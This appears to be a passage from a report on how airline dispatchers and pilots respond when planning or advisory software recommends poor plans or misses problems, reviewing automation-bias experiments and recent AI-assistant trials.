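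Timing is another difficulty, because the table counts a flag as a success however late it comes. Dekker and Woods studied this by asking four controllers, a pilot and a dispatcher to manage an imagined future airspace in which aircraft chose their own routes. An aircraft lost its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting, near a stream of rush-hour traffic. One participant said that taking control of every incoming aircraft would have been "a mad scramble". Taking control of only the nearest ones risked steering them into the others. A general warning was little use because nobody knew where the aircraft without a radio would go. The group did not agree on a solution and finally left the problem to the pilots.

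Dekker and Woods conclude that early intervention is hard to justify because there is little evidence of trouble, while late intervention is hard to carry out because the trouble is well under way. They argue that automatic alerts do not remove this dilemma because designers typically set the threshold too early or too late. Their study was small and exploratory, and it used still pictures of a radar screen with no time limit. Dispatchers also usually have longer to act than controllers, but they face the same choice over a storm. A flag three hours before departure will often prove unnecessary, while one after take-off leaves only the options the remaining fuel allows. Dekker and Woods propose that the software report its growing difficulty as a situation develops, so that the person can look into it before the software can no longer handle it.

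Dispatchers pay little attention to unflagged flights, although in the US they remain responsible for them. As a result, the airline gets complaints about false alarms, all of which dispatchers see, but none about most of the problems the system misses. If the airline responds by moving from the original setting to the strict one, dispatchers get fewer alerts and are happier, but the number of missed problems almost triples. The airline would discover this increase only by checking some of the unflagged flights.

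### When US airlines began choosing their own routes

In the 1990s the FAA gave airlines more control over their routes in two stages. *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System*, a study with NASA by Smith, Billings and colleagues (1999), used the change to compare three ways of sharing control. Under management by directive, FAA traffic managers assigned the route. Under management by permission, which began in 1992, an airline could request a different one. Under management by exception, from 1995, the airline filed the route it wanted, within limits, and the FAA stepped in only when weather or traffic required it. In this last arrangement the airline acts and the FAA handles the exceptions, so the roles differ from those of a tool and its user, but the problem of who knows what is similar.

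Asking the FAA for permission worked well but needed many people, since every request took up staff time at both the airline and the FAA. One airline made 15,279 requests in a year. The FAA approved 75% of them, and the airline estimated that it saved 13.4 million pounds of fuel. Airlines thought that the FAA was sometimes too cautious.

Management by exception removed both that work and the conversations. In another set of airline data, covering five months, the predicted savings were 17.7 million pounds of fuel on 21,334 flights. Smith and colleagues then compared predicted and actual fuel use on 267 regularly repeated flights. Of these, 94 (35%) routinely burned more than predicted, and about a fifth of those 94 lost the whole expected saving. One flight from Dallas to Orange County, California, was supposed to save 759 pounds compared with the FAA's preferred route, but it burned 1,013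 pounds more than predicted, a net loss of 254 pounds.

Some of the gap could have come from errors in the fuel predictions, so the researchers had students follow flights from Los Angeles to Dallas. Dispatchers were filing a northern route that became overloaded during the midday rush of arrivals, and the FAA was moving aircraft to a longer southern route in flight. It rerouted 39% of the observed flights at one departure time and 33% at another. The dispatchers could not see the traffic that caused these changes. One compared filing routes under the new system to "shooting ducks in the dark". Under the older system, they had learned about such bottlenecks by asking for permission.

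Smith and colleagues thought the new system's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and did not recommend going back to the old one. They proposed giving dispatchers records of where delays regularly arose. In their analysis, management by exception works when the person in control has the necessary information or is prompted to consult someone who does. They still saw a need for directives where airlines compete, since one flight crossing a busy departure path can delay an airport's departures by 10–15%.

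The same reasoning suggests that an airline could use different arrangements for different decisions within the same tool. For example, it could let the software make small route changes unaided but require a dispatcher's permission to change an alternate. Each request would take time, but it would also show the dispatcher how the software chooses alternates and where it goes wrong.

In another case from the analysis, a flight became an exception after everyone believed it was settled. A Boeing 727 was flying from Dallas to Miami, where thunderstorms were moving towards the airport. The dispatcher and the captain agreed on a route down Florida's east coast, ahead of the weather. A controller then sent the aircraft back to the west coast because of traffic. The crew did not tell the dispatcher, who had turned to about 30 other flights.

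The storms closed Miami just as the 727 was preparing to turn east for its approach, so controllers put it in a holding pattern. The airports it could have diverted to were either closed by the same storms or on the far side of them. Low on fuel, the crew flew through the line of thunderstorms in very heavy turbulence and landed at Miami with no serious injuries.

Smith and colleagues suggested software that would alert the dispatcher to a significant change of route, which would probably have helped here. They also warned that dispatchers might come to depend on the alerts, and that designers would not anticipate every situation. The hardest danger to detect is a crew's failure to act. A controller's change of route shows up as a difference from the plan, but a crew that should have turned away from a storm and has not is still on the planned route, so there is no difference to detect.

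## What people do when the tool recommends a poor plan

When a dispatcher opens a flagged flight, the tool often shows a proposed solution beside the problem. A good proposal saves time, but accepting a poor one is a commission error that puts a qualified person's signature on a flawed plan. The signatures on a US dispatch release protect a flight only if the people signing can still recognise a poor plan after software has recommended it.

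### Thirty pilots and three versions of a planning tool

In the best-known test of how people respond to a poor recommendation, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 pilots from eight major airlines a tool for rerouting an aircraft in flight (*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*). The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The tool showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and it calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes for any route a pilot considered.

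The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions. In the first, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on navigation points. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. In the third, the computer did this automatically, showing a route free of forecast turbulence and rain as soon as it detected a problem, although pilots could still draw routes or ask for others.

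Among products on the market in 2026, Flightkeys resembles the second version and Flyways the third.

Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made the choice described.

| Flight | Choice | Drew own routes | Could ask for a route | Saw a route at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | The computer's route, close to the storms | 2 | 9 | 9 |
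| 2. Oakland to Joliet | The faster northern side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | The poor route between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | The northern side, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### When the suggested route was reasonable

In Case 1, a line of storms blocked the way, and all 30 pilots went around its northern end. Most of those who could get the computer's route took it. Six of the ten who drew their own routes stayed farther from the storms.

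Part of that difference is to be expected, since a pilot who never sees the computer's route is unlikely to draw exactly the same one. But all six chose a wider margin, and their remarks show they were allowing for an error in the forecast. Layton and colleagues attribute this to having to draw the route one leg at a time. These pilots reached a point where they could either turn towards the destination, close to the storms, or continue on a more northerly leg. To decide, they zoomed in on that stretch of the map and saw how narrow the margin was. Pilots who already had a complete route mostly checked it on the national map, where it looked fine.

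The researchers had expected suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not foreseen that Case 1 would show this effect. When they designed the case, they missed the same uncertainty in the weather that pilots given a ready-made route did.

The computer's influence did no harm in Case 1, where both routes were acceptable, and it helped in Case 2. In Case 2, pilots could pass the storms to the north or the south. The southern storm looked smaller, but that side had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. Only one of the 20 pilots who could get the computer's route did not choose the northern side, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

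Of the ten pilots who could ask the computer for a route, only three looked at the winds, yet nine chose the better side because the computer had taken the wind into account. A good tool should do that, but if its wind data had been wrong, most of the group would have had no reason to notice.

### A route between two severe storms

Case 3 began two minutes after take-off from Cheyenne, Wyoming. Thunderstorms were scattered along the way to San Antonio, Texas, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. The aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000 feet. A western route avoided the worst storms but had moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. An eastern route ran between two large, severe storms.

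The computer treated the forecast as certain. It searched for a route with no predicted turbulence or rain, found the gap between the two storms, and proposed it. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two could have merged across the route, but the software had no way to consider that. (As the StormScope tests showed, locating a storm an hour ahead was still difficult in 2026.)

The tool would have offered the western route instead to a pilot who allowed light turbulence and rain. The stricter limits led to the more dangerous plan because they excluded a route with some predicted turbulence and did not account for the chance that the gap would close. An operator that sets such limits for its dispatchers could make the same mistake while trying to be cautious.

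This is an example of brittleness, meaning poor performance in situations a tool's designers did not anticipate. Layton and colleagues chose the case because they knew the tool would fail and wanted to see whether pilots would use their own knowledge of storms to reject its suggestion.

Four of the ten pilots who saw the eastern route from the start chose it, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten who drew their own. Nobody flew any of the routes, so calling the eastern one "poor" is the researchers' judgement. At least two of the pilots who had chosen it said after the session that the western route was better.

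Pilots who drew their own routes made other mistakes. Two made six attempts each before settling on a plan, and one went all the way around the eastern side of the storms, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

### What four pilots out of ten can prove

People often cite this case as proof that recommendations mislead experts. Smith, McCoy and colleagues' report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, says that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* wrongly says that a majority of pilots accepted the poor plan.

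The groups were too small to support either statement. If the version of the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 1 against 4 about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.30). Layton and colleagues reported no test of the route choice in Case 3, but a chi-square test of all three groups, the kind they used in the first two cases, also gives about 0.30. Only one of the pilots who drew their own routes chose poorly, so seven of the ten who saw the suggestion would have had to accept it for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

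The 40% figure is very uncertain, since four out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If the true rates were 10% and 40%, a study would need nearly 40 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An airline that tries a new tool on ten dispatchers and sees no harm has therefore learned little about whether the tool makes poor choices more likely.

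The order of the cases also limits the result. By Case 3, the pilots in the third group had already seen two good suggestions, which may have made them more willing to accept another. This order makes the test more realistic, since dispatchers also see bad recommendations after many good ones, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the suggestion from the effect of the tool's track record.

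Still, Cases 1 and 2 add to the evidence from Case 3. Their significant results show that the computer's suggestions changed which routes pilots chose, and the remarks in Case 1 show how a suggestion can draw attention away from uncertainty. A poor suggestion therefore probably makes a poor choice more likely, though the experiment does not establish by how much.

But if the counts were exactly right, and an airline had 990 flights like Case 2 and 10 like Case 3, showing routes immediately instead of having pilots draw them would save about 53 hours of flying in total and send three more aircraft between severe storms. The airline's reports would show the hours saved, but the three flights might well land without incident and so never appear in them.

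### Why pilots who looked at alternatives still chose the poor route

At least three of the four pilots in the third group who accepted the poor route in Case 3 must have examined an alternative first, because nine of the group's ten pilots worked out routes on more than one side of the storms. Five of the pilots who drew their own routes did the same, as did three of those who could ask for one. Complacency, in the sense of accepting what the screen showed without looking further, therefore seems a poor explanation for the result.

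Layton and colleagues report that several participants noted the computer's eastern route, then produced the western one themselves, either by drawing it or by changing the limits. When they checked the western route, they found turbulence and rejected it. They had thought of no other plausible route, so they went back to the eastern one.

The pilots rejected the western route for its turbulence alone, without weighing that against the risk of flying between two storms on the computer's route. They then accepted that route by default and showed no sign of asking how the weather on either side of it might change. In effect, they judged the alternative by a stricter standard than the computer's suggestion.

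One pilot in the third group followed this pattern closely. He compared the fuel and arrival times of the suggested and original routes before looking at any weather. He then drew a western route, found moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet, and took the suggestion. In the debriefing he said he would have preferred a western route.

The same kind of reasoning misled the one pilot who drew the eastern route without any help. At each navigation point, he chose the next point only by which was farther from the nearest storm. Each choice was sensible, but together they led him between the two severe storms, and he never compared the whole route with a western one. Some pilots also planned the first part of the flight from the forecast map when they should have used the current one, apparently without realising which was on the screen.

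For this reason, Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. A designer can learn from it that people trusted the tool too much, but not what to change. The explanation that people fail to scrutinize a default is more useful, though it rests on a few pilots' remarks.

An airline can use its logs to find cases where nobody looked at an alternative route, but the logs are weak evidence that anyone compared the alternative fairly with the recommendation. A log might show that dispatchers opened the map, tried a second route and spent several minutes before accepting the recommendation. Most of the pilots who accepted the poor route would have produced a similar log.

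Case 4, on the way to New Orleans, had no clearly right answer. The northern route saved 368 pounds of fuel and 3 minutes, but the storm was moving slowly towards it, and pilots normally prefer to pass a storm on the upwind side. Ten of the 30 chose the southern route. The computer's suggestion made no significant difference, perhaps because there were so few sensible routes. A pilot who rejects a recommendation in such a case may value a wider margin more than the fuel, so an airline shouldn't count every rejection as a mistake by the user or the tool.

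### The repetition with dispatchers

Dispatchers might resist a poor suggestion better than pilots, because they compare routes all day. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. The researchers studied when the computer's suggestions improved or worsened the dispatchers' planning, and how the dispatchers' thinking changed.

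Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, draw on both the pilots and the dispatchers. They conclude that a recommendation that arrives early in a person's evaluation can significantly change how they judge the situation and compare the alternatives. A poor recommendation at that stage can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

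The usual remedy for brittle software is to keep a person "in the loop" to make the final decision. How well this works depends on what the software does before the person decides. A dispatcher who studies the weather before seeing a recommendation has something to compare it with, which is why some designers delay the recommendation.

The dispatcher study is much closer to the setting of an airline's control centre, but its groups are still small. If the 27 people were divided evenly among the three versions, each group had nine, one fewer than in the pilot study.

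### Wrong advice about engines and ice

Two cockpit experiments point the same way under more time pressure. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had airline crews in a simulator deal with ambiguous signs of an engine fire. The checklist led them towards shutting down the wrong engine. Of the crews with an electronic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft, 75% followed the wrong advice, compared with 25% of those with a traditional paper checklist. The crews with the electronic version also discussed less information before they acted. (Mosier and other colleagues returned to the subject in 1998 with an experiment that also covered problems the automation missed.)

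A quarter of the crews made the mistake even with a paper checklist, so the electronic one appears to have made an existing error more common. This may be because a checklist that senses the aircraft's systems seems to have already confirmed the diagnosis. A planning tool that marks a route as checked for weather, fuel and airspace could give a dispatcher the same impression.

*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two ways of presenting advice about ice on an aircraft. Ice on the wing or tail can cause a loss of control, but the two call for nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a "status" display that reported the icing condition, and nine had a "command" display that told them what to do.

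The status and command displays both helped pilots when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than those with no aid. The loss was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A pilot who follows a wrong command doesn't have to work out the response, whereas a pilot who reads a wrong status report does, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as the report implies.

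Sarter and Schroeder therefore favoured status displays wherever an aid is not perfectly reliable. In dispatch, a status display would warn that storms may block the route at a certain time, while a command display would propose a new route. However, dispatchers who received only the warning could mistakenly choose the slower side of the storms, as four pilots did in Case 2. An airline has to judge whether its dispatchers would more often accept a poor recommendation from the tool or miss a good route without it.

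### An AI assistant and the wrong flap setting

None of those tools could hold a conversation. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, March 2025) reported a simulator experiment in which pilots could ask a language model questions. Twenty-three pilots volunteered to fly a Beech G36, a small single-engine aircraft, out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. Private pilots were over-represented and airline pilots under-represented.

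The flight was designed to be very difficult. The aircraft was at its maximum weight, and the 39°C heat made the air as thin as it normally is at about 14,000 feet. The wind favoured runway 09, but that runway slopes uphill and leads into a box canyon, so taking off in the opposite direction was safer.

One group of pilots had Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. It could search the aircraft's manuals, airport information and instructional videos, and it answered when a pilot typed or spoke a question. The other group had LISA, which the researchers built from accident and near-accident reports using fixed rules and machine learning. LISA received live data from the simulated aircraft and issued short warnings without being asked. Pilots did not know which assistant the researchers had designed.

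In the first scenario, the engine was producing too little power, and the only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. The right decision was not to take off. Every pilot with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident.

In the second scenario, the engine worked normally and each pilot had two attempts to climb to 14,500 feet. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with 4 of the 11 (36%) with the language model. Nine of those 11 had stopped using the model by then. Many pilots had found its answers long-winded.

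The two who still consulted it asked about the flaps, panels on the wing that add lift at low speed. The G36's handbook called for flaps up in these conditions, but most of the pilots assumed that the aircraft would take off better with them slightly extended, as many training aircraft do. The model could search the aircraft's manuals, yet it confidently gave the wrong setting, and its answer removed the two pilots' doubts. Arnold and colleagues report that this contributed to both of their crashes.

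These pilots began with a common but mistaken belief, and the tool confirmed it, whereas the commission error in Case 3 began with the computer's suggestion, which shaped what the pilots examined. A dispatcher who asks a chatbot "is this alternate suitable?" could run the same risk as the pilots here if the model tends to confirm the assumption behind the question.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the language model made flying more dangerous overall, because no group flew without an assistant. Seven of the 11 pilots failed the second scenario. If the two who took the model's advice were among them, five of the nine who ignored it also failed. The difference between two out of two and five out of nine could easily be due to chance, and both pilots might have crashed without the advice.

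LISA also differed from the language model in several ways at once, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. LISA had live flight data and gave warnings unprompted, while the language model only answered questions, and the pilots in the first scenario did not know to ask the one they needed. The researchers based both scenarios on real accidents, and LISA's knowledge came from accident reports, so they tested it in the kind of situation its designers had anticipated. A test for brittleness would use situations they had not anticipated. LISA's success suggests that short, timely warnings can help when they are right. The researchers did not test how pilots would respond to a wrong warning from LISA, and pilots who had come to rely on it might have followed that too.

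Much stronger models than Claude 3 Opus were available by late 2026, and they would probably make this mistake less often, so the error is no longer a good measure of AI. The way the pilots used the answer is still relevant, because a better model will also give its rare wrong answers fluently.

### Trials of newer assistants

Larger organisations have since tested assistants with professional pilots. JARVIS, an EU-funded project led by Collins Aerospace, is developing one for the cockpit, one for air traffic controllers and one for airports. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a trial of the cockpit assistant with 21 commercial pilots at DLR, the German Aerospace Centre, between 29 September and 30 October 2025. It does not name the AI model the assistant uses.

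Each pilot flew three situations in a simulator, once with the assistant and once without it. The Telluride experiment lacked this comparison. The assistant followed radio instructions during taxiing and take-off, supported decisions in the cruise, and helped prepare the arrival. The researchers recorded the pilots' decisions and workload and tracked their eye movements. The eye tracking could show whether pilots still look at the underlying information after the assistant offers an answer.

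CORDIS's description includes no case in which the assistant gave wrong advice. Without such a case, a trial can measure the benefits of good recommendations but not the harm from bad ones. That harm matters especially here because the project is preparing for flights with one pilot in the cockpit for some or all of the journey, without a second pilot who might question a poor plan.

When DLR (2025) announced the trial that November, its researchers still had to evaluate the data. CORDIS now lists a validation report for each of the three assistants among the project's outputs, where a buyer can look for the findings. The assistant for controllers, which proposes ways to keep aircraft apart, had its first real-time session from 24 to 28 March 2025, according to ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university that hosted it.

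In a US trial reported by FlightGlobal, 24 student test pilots from the Air Force flew a Learjet 25 with and without an AI copilot. Researchers used a simulator for combinations of failures too dangerous to try in flight. The researchers wanted to know how the software affected workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous faults, the kind that misled the crews with the electronic checklist. In January, Stanford University (2026) said that the team was still analysing the results and had built a new version that could talk to pilots and had vision capabilities.

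## What people do when the tool misses a problem

A poor recommendation at least gives the dispatcher a route to examine. When the tool misses a problem, the flight looks the same on the screen as one without problems, so the dispatcher has no particular reason to open it. Researchers have studied this situation since the early 1990s. They usually give people several tasks at once, let software handle one of them, and make the software miss something the people could have seen themselves.

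### Steady automation and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used a simplified flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. Participants manually kept a marker on a target and managed the fuel, while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. If the software failed to correct one, the participant was supposed to notice and step in.

The gauges showed 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. For some participants, the software missed the same number each time, either 2 or 7. For the rest, it alternated between missing 2 and missing 7 from one ten-minute period to the next. Participants whose software missed a constant number caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, and those whose software alternated caught 82%.

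The 33% includes people whose software missed nearly half of all malfunctions. They seem to have stopped looking more because the software's performance was consistent than because it was good. Airlines wouldn't buy a tool designed to become less reliable every ten minutes, but the result suggests that dispatchers are most likely to miss a failure after a long run of ordinary days.

Participants caught nearly all the failures when monitoring the gauges was their only task, however reliable the software was. The failures were therefore easy to see for anyone watching the gauges.

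In that experiment the software failed every few minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested a single failure in a 30-minute session. People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing it than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had no automation. More of them caught it when it happened in the first ten minutes than when it happened in the last ten. People who only had to watch the engine gauges did equally well early and late.

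Another group had no automation and watched for a change in a plain visual signal. Their performance also got worse over time. Part of the decline therefore comes from watching for something rare, and it would affect a dispatcher near the end of a shift even without software.

### The same events with and without an aid

The 1993 experiment compared steady automation with variable automation. Researchers also need a group that works without an aid to find out whether the aid makes people miss things they would otherwise catch. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 students. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 1999.

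The students followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges. They had to deal with 100 events over eight short "flights". Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for handling them. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen.

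Too much faith in the aid does not explain these results, because students estimated that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* also notes that people often underestimate how reliable an aid is. People can therefore rely on a tool they underrate. If dispatchers say in a survey that they don't fully trust their software, that is poor evidence that they check it.

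The aid still improved the overall score. The table breaks down the average results by what the aid did. Where Skitka gives only totals, the breakdown is calculated by subtraction.

| What the aid did | Number of events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
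| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid got 11 more events right than students without it when the aid was correct, but 6 fewer when it was wrong. This is a net benefit if all events matter equally, as they did here, but the aid would do more harm than good if the 12 events it got wrong were the dangerous ones.

The unaided students responded to almost all of the six unannounced events but handled only 82% of the 88 ordinary ones correctly. The scoring probably explains some of this gap, because any response to the six counted as noticing the event, while responses to the 88 had to be right. The comparison of 41% with 3% is still fair, because the researchers scored both groups the same way.

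In a second experiment, Skitka's team tested whether a partner helps by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The partner helped watch for events while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Across all crews, students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events (31%), and having a partner made no significant difference.

If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment should have detected an improvement that large, though it could have missed a small one. The partners evidently did not work as independent checks, perhaps because both were waiting for the same aid to alert them. A captain and a dispatcher who watch the same alerts could have the same weakness.

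### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Professionals make these errors too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, where computer displays replace most dials. In several events, the automation failed without an alert. For example, an instruction to change altitude or heading did not load correctly, although the pilots could have seen this on their displays. The pilots missed 55% of these failures.

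The pilots also received a false engine fire message, and all of them shut down the engine. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire that they could check.

Some pilots later "remembered" signs that would have confirmed the fire but were never there. When an airline asks a dispatcher after an incident what they checked, the dispatcher may likewise give an honest but wrong answer. It would be useful to compare that answer with a log of the screens the dispatcher opened.

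Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would have to justify their decisions, hoping that this accountability would reduce the errors, but it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, checked more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel accountable.

The 55% figure alone does not show that the automation caused the errors, because no group of pilots flew the same events without automation. Skitka's experiment compared students working with and without automation, but on a much simpler task.

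In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted when two aircraft would come too close to each other (a conflict). The simulated traffic was difficult because pilots could choose their own routes. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they worked without the aid.

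The researchers also tracked the controllers' eye movements. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often with the aid than when working manually. Those who caught it had looked about as often in both conditions. This is some of the most direct evidence that people miss a tool's failures because they look less at the underlying information, but it is a correlation, since the researchers did not randomly assign controllers to look more or less.

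### No advice compared with wrong advice

A tool that gives no advice and a tool that gives bad advice can lead to the same accident, but users do not respond to them equally well. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two in a simulation of a spacecraft's cabin air system. Participants diagnosed faults, most of them with an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. A control group never had the aid.

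Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. Participants whose advice disappeared took longer to reach a diagnosis and were somewhat less accurate. They had to start from the beginning, but nothing was pointing them towards a wrong answer.

This does not mean that a missed problem is the milder failure in dispatch. Participants had come to expect advice with each fault, so its absence could have been a clue. But a dispatcher sees no flag on most flights and will not notice that one is missing. Participants also had only one system to diagnose, while the dispatcher must first work out which of 45 flights needs a diagnosis.

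The design did remove a flaw in earlier comparisons, in which participants expected one kind of error more than the other. Here both failures surprised participants, as a rare failure would surprise a dispatcher.

### Where the attention goes

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* argues that people with several tasks look less at the one the software handles and put the effort into the ones they have to do themselves. The 1993 results fit this explanation well, since the failures to monitor disappeared when people had no other tasks.

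Psychologists have turned the idea into a model of where people look. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives it in this form:

*chance of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value*

Salience is how much something stands out. Effort is the work of moving attention to it, expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that something will happen there, and value is how much the task matters. For an unflagged flight on a filtered dashboard, salience is low, opening the plan takes some effort, and the dispatcher has learned from using a good tool to expect no problem. Only the value of the task gives the dispatcher a reason to check that flight, and the dispatcher's other flights matter too.

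The formula also explains why better automation can make its failures harder to catch, since each correct result lowers expectancy a little further. Wickens calls the general pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Across many experiments, the more work the automation did, the more it helped when it was right and the worse people performed when it first failed.

Wickens gives the example of an experiment in which participants practised for several hours with a robotic arm whose automation worked perfectly. In the seventh trial, the automation received wrong coordinates and steered the arm towards a table. Participants who had been letting an autopilot move the arm did better than the others while the coordinates were right, but worse once the coordinates were wrong. Wickens attributes this to a loss of awareness of what the system was doing. Across experiments,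 this link was weak but statistically significant, and Wickens points out that it does not prove causation.

Shifting attention away from a reliable tool can be sensible. A dispatcher who stops rereading fuel calculations that software has done correctly for years may use the time to call a captain about a line of storms. The decision is reasonable even if one of the calculations later turns out to be wrong.

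Reports of real incidents support the attention account. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron (2019) reviews an analysis of 143 reports that flight crews and others filed with NASA's confidential reporting system between 1986 and 1992. The main problem was failure to monitor. The most frequent reason was distraction by another task, and over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent one.

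Gawron's example of distraction is the crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami on 29 December 1972. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude.

The evidence is weaker on what people do with the attention they save. If they moved it to their other tasks, they should do those tasks better. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid followed the target no better than students without it and found the work just as difficult. Gawron describes another experiment in which 40 students first answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation. Those who scored high for "complacency potential" did worse both at monitoring the automation and at steering by hand, so they had not simply neglected the monitoring to steer better.

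Some people may therefore be reducing their effort rather than shifting it to other tasks. Skitka found that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map missed more events (a correlation of 0.44). They reported this feeling after the session, so some may have been explaining their errors to themselves. If an airline's dispatchers are not checking the tool's work because they are overloaded, fewer flights per desk should help. But if they believe that checking has become the software's job, they may check no more with 20 flights than with 45.

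### Is complacency an explanation or a label?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that complacency explains nothing. Investigators find that a crew failed to check something, call the crew complacent, and then cite the missed check as evidence of complacency. The reasoning is circular, so no evidence could prove it wrong, and it does not tell anyone what to change.

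This objection applies to the definition NASA's reporting system uses. As Gawron quotes it, complacency is "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Incident reports don't measure self-satisfaction, and after a crash, any assumption that the system was in a satisfactory state looks unjustified.

Defenders of the concept reply that experiments do not infer complacency from an accident after it has happened. Parasuraman and colleagues set the software's reliability in advance, kept everything else the same, and found a large difference in how many failures people caught. They did not have to guess what the participants felt. The 2010 review therefore defines complacency by behaviour and requires a measurable loss of performance.

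A computer simulation also suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a character flaw. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a network of simple units that learns from experience and has no attitudes. The network reproduced the decline in monitoring, the benefit of variable reliability, the effect of more complex tasks, and the improvement that occurs when people occasionally take back control.

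These replies justify using the term "complacency" in research, but not in most accident reports. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still holds when an investigator uses the word without measuring how often the crew looked at something and how often they should have.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) questioned the experiments. A person with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore does not prove that the person looked too little. To show that, researchers would first have to work out how often an ideal observer would have looked, and few had done so.

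Under the assumptions of the 150-flight example, a dispatcher would spend an average of 13.5 hours checking unflagged flights to find one problem. If missing that problem would mean two hours of rework, the best policy is to leave those flights unchecked, and a dispatcher who misses a problem has done nothing wrong. If missing it could lead to the loss of an aircraft, leaving them unchecked falls far short of the standard. Participants in the experiments had no such consequences to weigh, so the 82% in the 1993 study shows that people could monitor better, but not that the extra effort was worthwhile.

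Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) answered part of this objection by choosing a task with a clear standard for verification. Their 24 participants used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system, and the researchers could list which readings a person had to check to verify each diagnosis. Participants generally checked fewer than that. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked the least. Part of the objection remains, because even an ideal user might not verify every diagnosis fully.

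In dispatch, the law sets part of the standard for how much to check. A US dispatcher who signs a release without looking at the weather or the plan has checked too little, however much checking would be ideal. But the airline may be mainly responsible rather than the dispatcher, because someone with 45 flights and time to examine only 15 will fall short on the other 30, however conscientious they are.

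### From the laboratory to the dispatch desk

None of these experiments tested dispatchers, and the aids failed much more often than a good planning tool does. Skitka's aid failed to announce an event about once every 11 minutes. If a dispatcher plans 45 flights a shift and works 220 shifts a year, a tool that errs on 0.1% of flights will make about ten errors a year, or one every 22 shifts.

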